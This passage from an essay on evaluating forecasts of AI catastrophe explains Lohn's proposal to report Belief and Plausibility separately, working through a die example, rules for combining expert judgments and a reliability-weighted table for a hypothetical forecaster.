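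Failing one of these checks is therefore a good reason to distrust a forecast, but passing them is a much weaker reason to trust it. The two groups in the study considered much the same arguments and understood each other fairly well, yet one group's median was about 170 times the other's. Someone could give a coherent, stable and well-researched defence of either number, but at least one of the numbers must be far from the best credence. Both might even be justified by Beddor's suggested standard if neither group could have done better, but that would not help a government decide which to use.

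### Reporting ignorance separately

A single probability may cause part of the trouble by mixing what forecasters know with what they don't. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes also asking experts to rate separately the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe.

His example is a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star, which measures the evidence for it, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the *Plausibility* of a star, which is whatever the evidence against it does not rule out, is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, measures our ignorance about the unseen sides. Lohn puts the probability at 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star. This assumes that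 the unseen sides are similar to the seen ones. Someone who thought each unseen side equally likely to be starred or blank would expect two and a half stars on the die and put the probability at 5/12.

The same probability can therefore stand for very different states of knowledge. The concerned group put the probability of a catastrophe at 25% when the study began. They might have had strong evidence on both sides, with 0.25 for a catastrophe, 0.75 against and nothing unknown, or almost no evidence, with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 unknown. In both cases a quarter of the evidence is for a catastrophe, but the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 25% in the first and 99.7% in the second. Lohn points out that the two groups could have had the same Belief in a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. The researchers had not asked the questions that would have shown whether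 this was so.

These measures are hard to combine. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and have independent evidence. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If it represents evidence against a catastrophe, the standard Dempster's rule keeps only the cases where the experts agree. They agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68), or 4.2%. Another rule counts the experts' disagreement as ignorance and gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

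He also says the proposal is meant to help people think and communicate about risk, more than to improve accuracy. It may well do that, but it makes a bad forecast harder to detect. An expert who claims complete ignorance has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 100%, which no outcome can contradict. A government would also need a rule for what to do when Belief is very low and Plausibility is very high.

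Lohn suggests multiplying an expert's evidence on each side by the expert's reliability and counting the rest as ignorance. A grader could apply this method to Mara by treating her as a witness who may be unreliable. If she presents her 10% as 0.1 for a catastrophe and 0.9 against, the grader would multiply both numbers by her reliability.

| Mara's reliability | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
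|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 8% | 28% |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 3% | 73% |

Lohn's formula gives a probability of 10% in every row, so the table shows differences that the single number doesn't. But to choose a row, the grader has to say how reliable Mara is about AI catastrophes, and that depends on which of her earlier forecasts were of the same type.
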